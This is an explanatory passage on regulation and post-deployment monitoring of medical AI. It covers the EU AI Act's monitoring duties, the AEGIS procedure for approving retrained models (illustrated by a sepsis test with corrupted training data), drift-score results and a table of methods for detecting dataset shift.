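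In the European Union, the Medical Devices Regulation already requires manufacturers to monitor their products after release. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems in medicine and other fields. Article 72 requires providers to monitor these systems, collect performance data and update the technical documentation, as *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) explains. But the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

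Harvey (2026) writes in *Sharp focus* that the UK, the EU and the US all moved more of their oversight of medical AI from approval to real-world use in 2026. He expects this to help patients only if regulators enforce the monitoring and someone pays for it.

AEGIS, published in October 2026, is an attempt to turn such rules into a working procedure. After each retraining, it approves the new version of the model, approves it with conditions, sends it for clinical review or rejects it. It separately raises an alarm if the version already in use appears to be at risk. This separation matters because both versions can fail at once, leaving the hospital with no safe model.

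Afdideh and colleagues created this situation in a test on sepsis data by corrupting a large batch of training data. The retrained model detected only 43% of sepsis cases, down from 82% for the previous version. Its AUROC was still 0.91, so a rule based on AUROC alone might have approved it. AEGIS rejected the retrained model because its rule also set a minimum sensitivity. It also raised an alarm about the version in use.

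Afdideh and colleagues also tested AEGIS's drift score, which uses Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests, on real data from two hospitals. With batches of 100 patients, the score perfectly separated the two hospitals' batches (AUROC 1.00) but never reached the threshold for minor drift. It reached that threshold in 11% of batches of 200 patients and in all batches of 500. It never reached the higher alarm threshold, which AEGIS reserves for extreme changes. The score detects only changes in the inputs. AEGIS can detect concept shift indirectly if the model's measured performance falls, but this requires reliable labels for the new data. The researchers used past records and describe their thresholds as illustrative, so the study shows that the procedure runs as designed but not that it protects patients.

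### Which additions catch which shifts

In this table, "a different mix of cases" means covariate shift or label shift. The entries for audits and sequential tests refer only to shifts that increase the model's errors.

| Addition | Different mix of cases | New classes | Changed answer or risk | Pipeline or equipment change | Outcomes altered by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labelled audit | Yes, slowly | If common enough | Yes, if the labels are current | Yes, slowly | No |
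| Sequential test of the error rate | Yes, as labels arrive | If common enough | Yes, as labels arrive | Yes, as labels arrive | No |
| Fixed cases with known answers | No | No | No | Yes, after the point of entry | No |
| Change record and side-by-side run | Rarely | If someone announces them | If someone announces it | Yes, if recorded or if both versions can run | No |
| Randomised or held-out decisions | No | No | If decisions hide the outcomes | No | Yes, within ethical limits |
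| User reports | Sometimes | If the errors are obvious | Sometimes | If the errors are obvious | Rarely |
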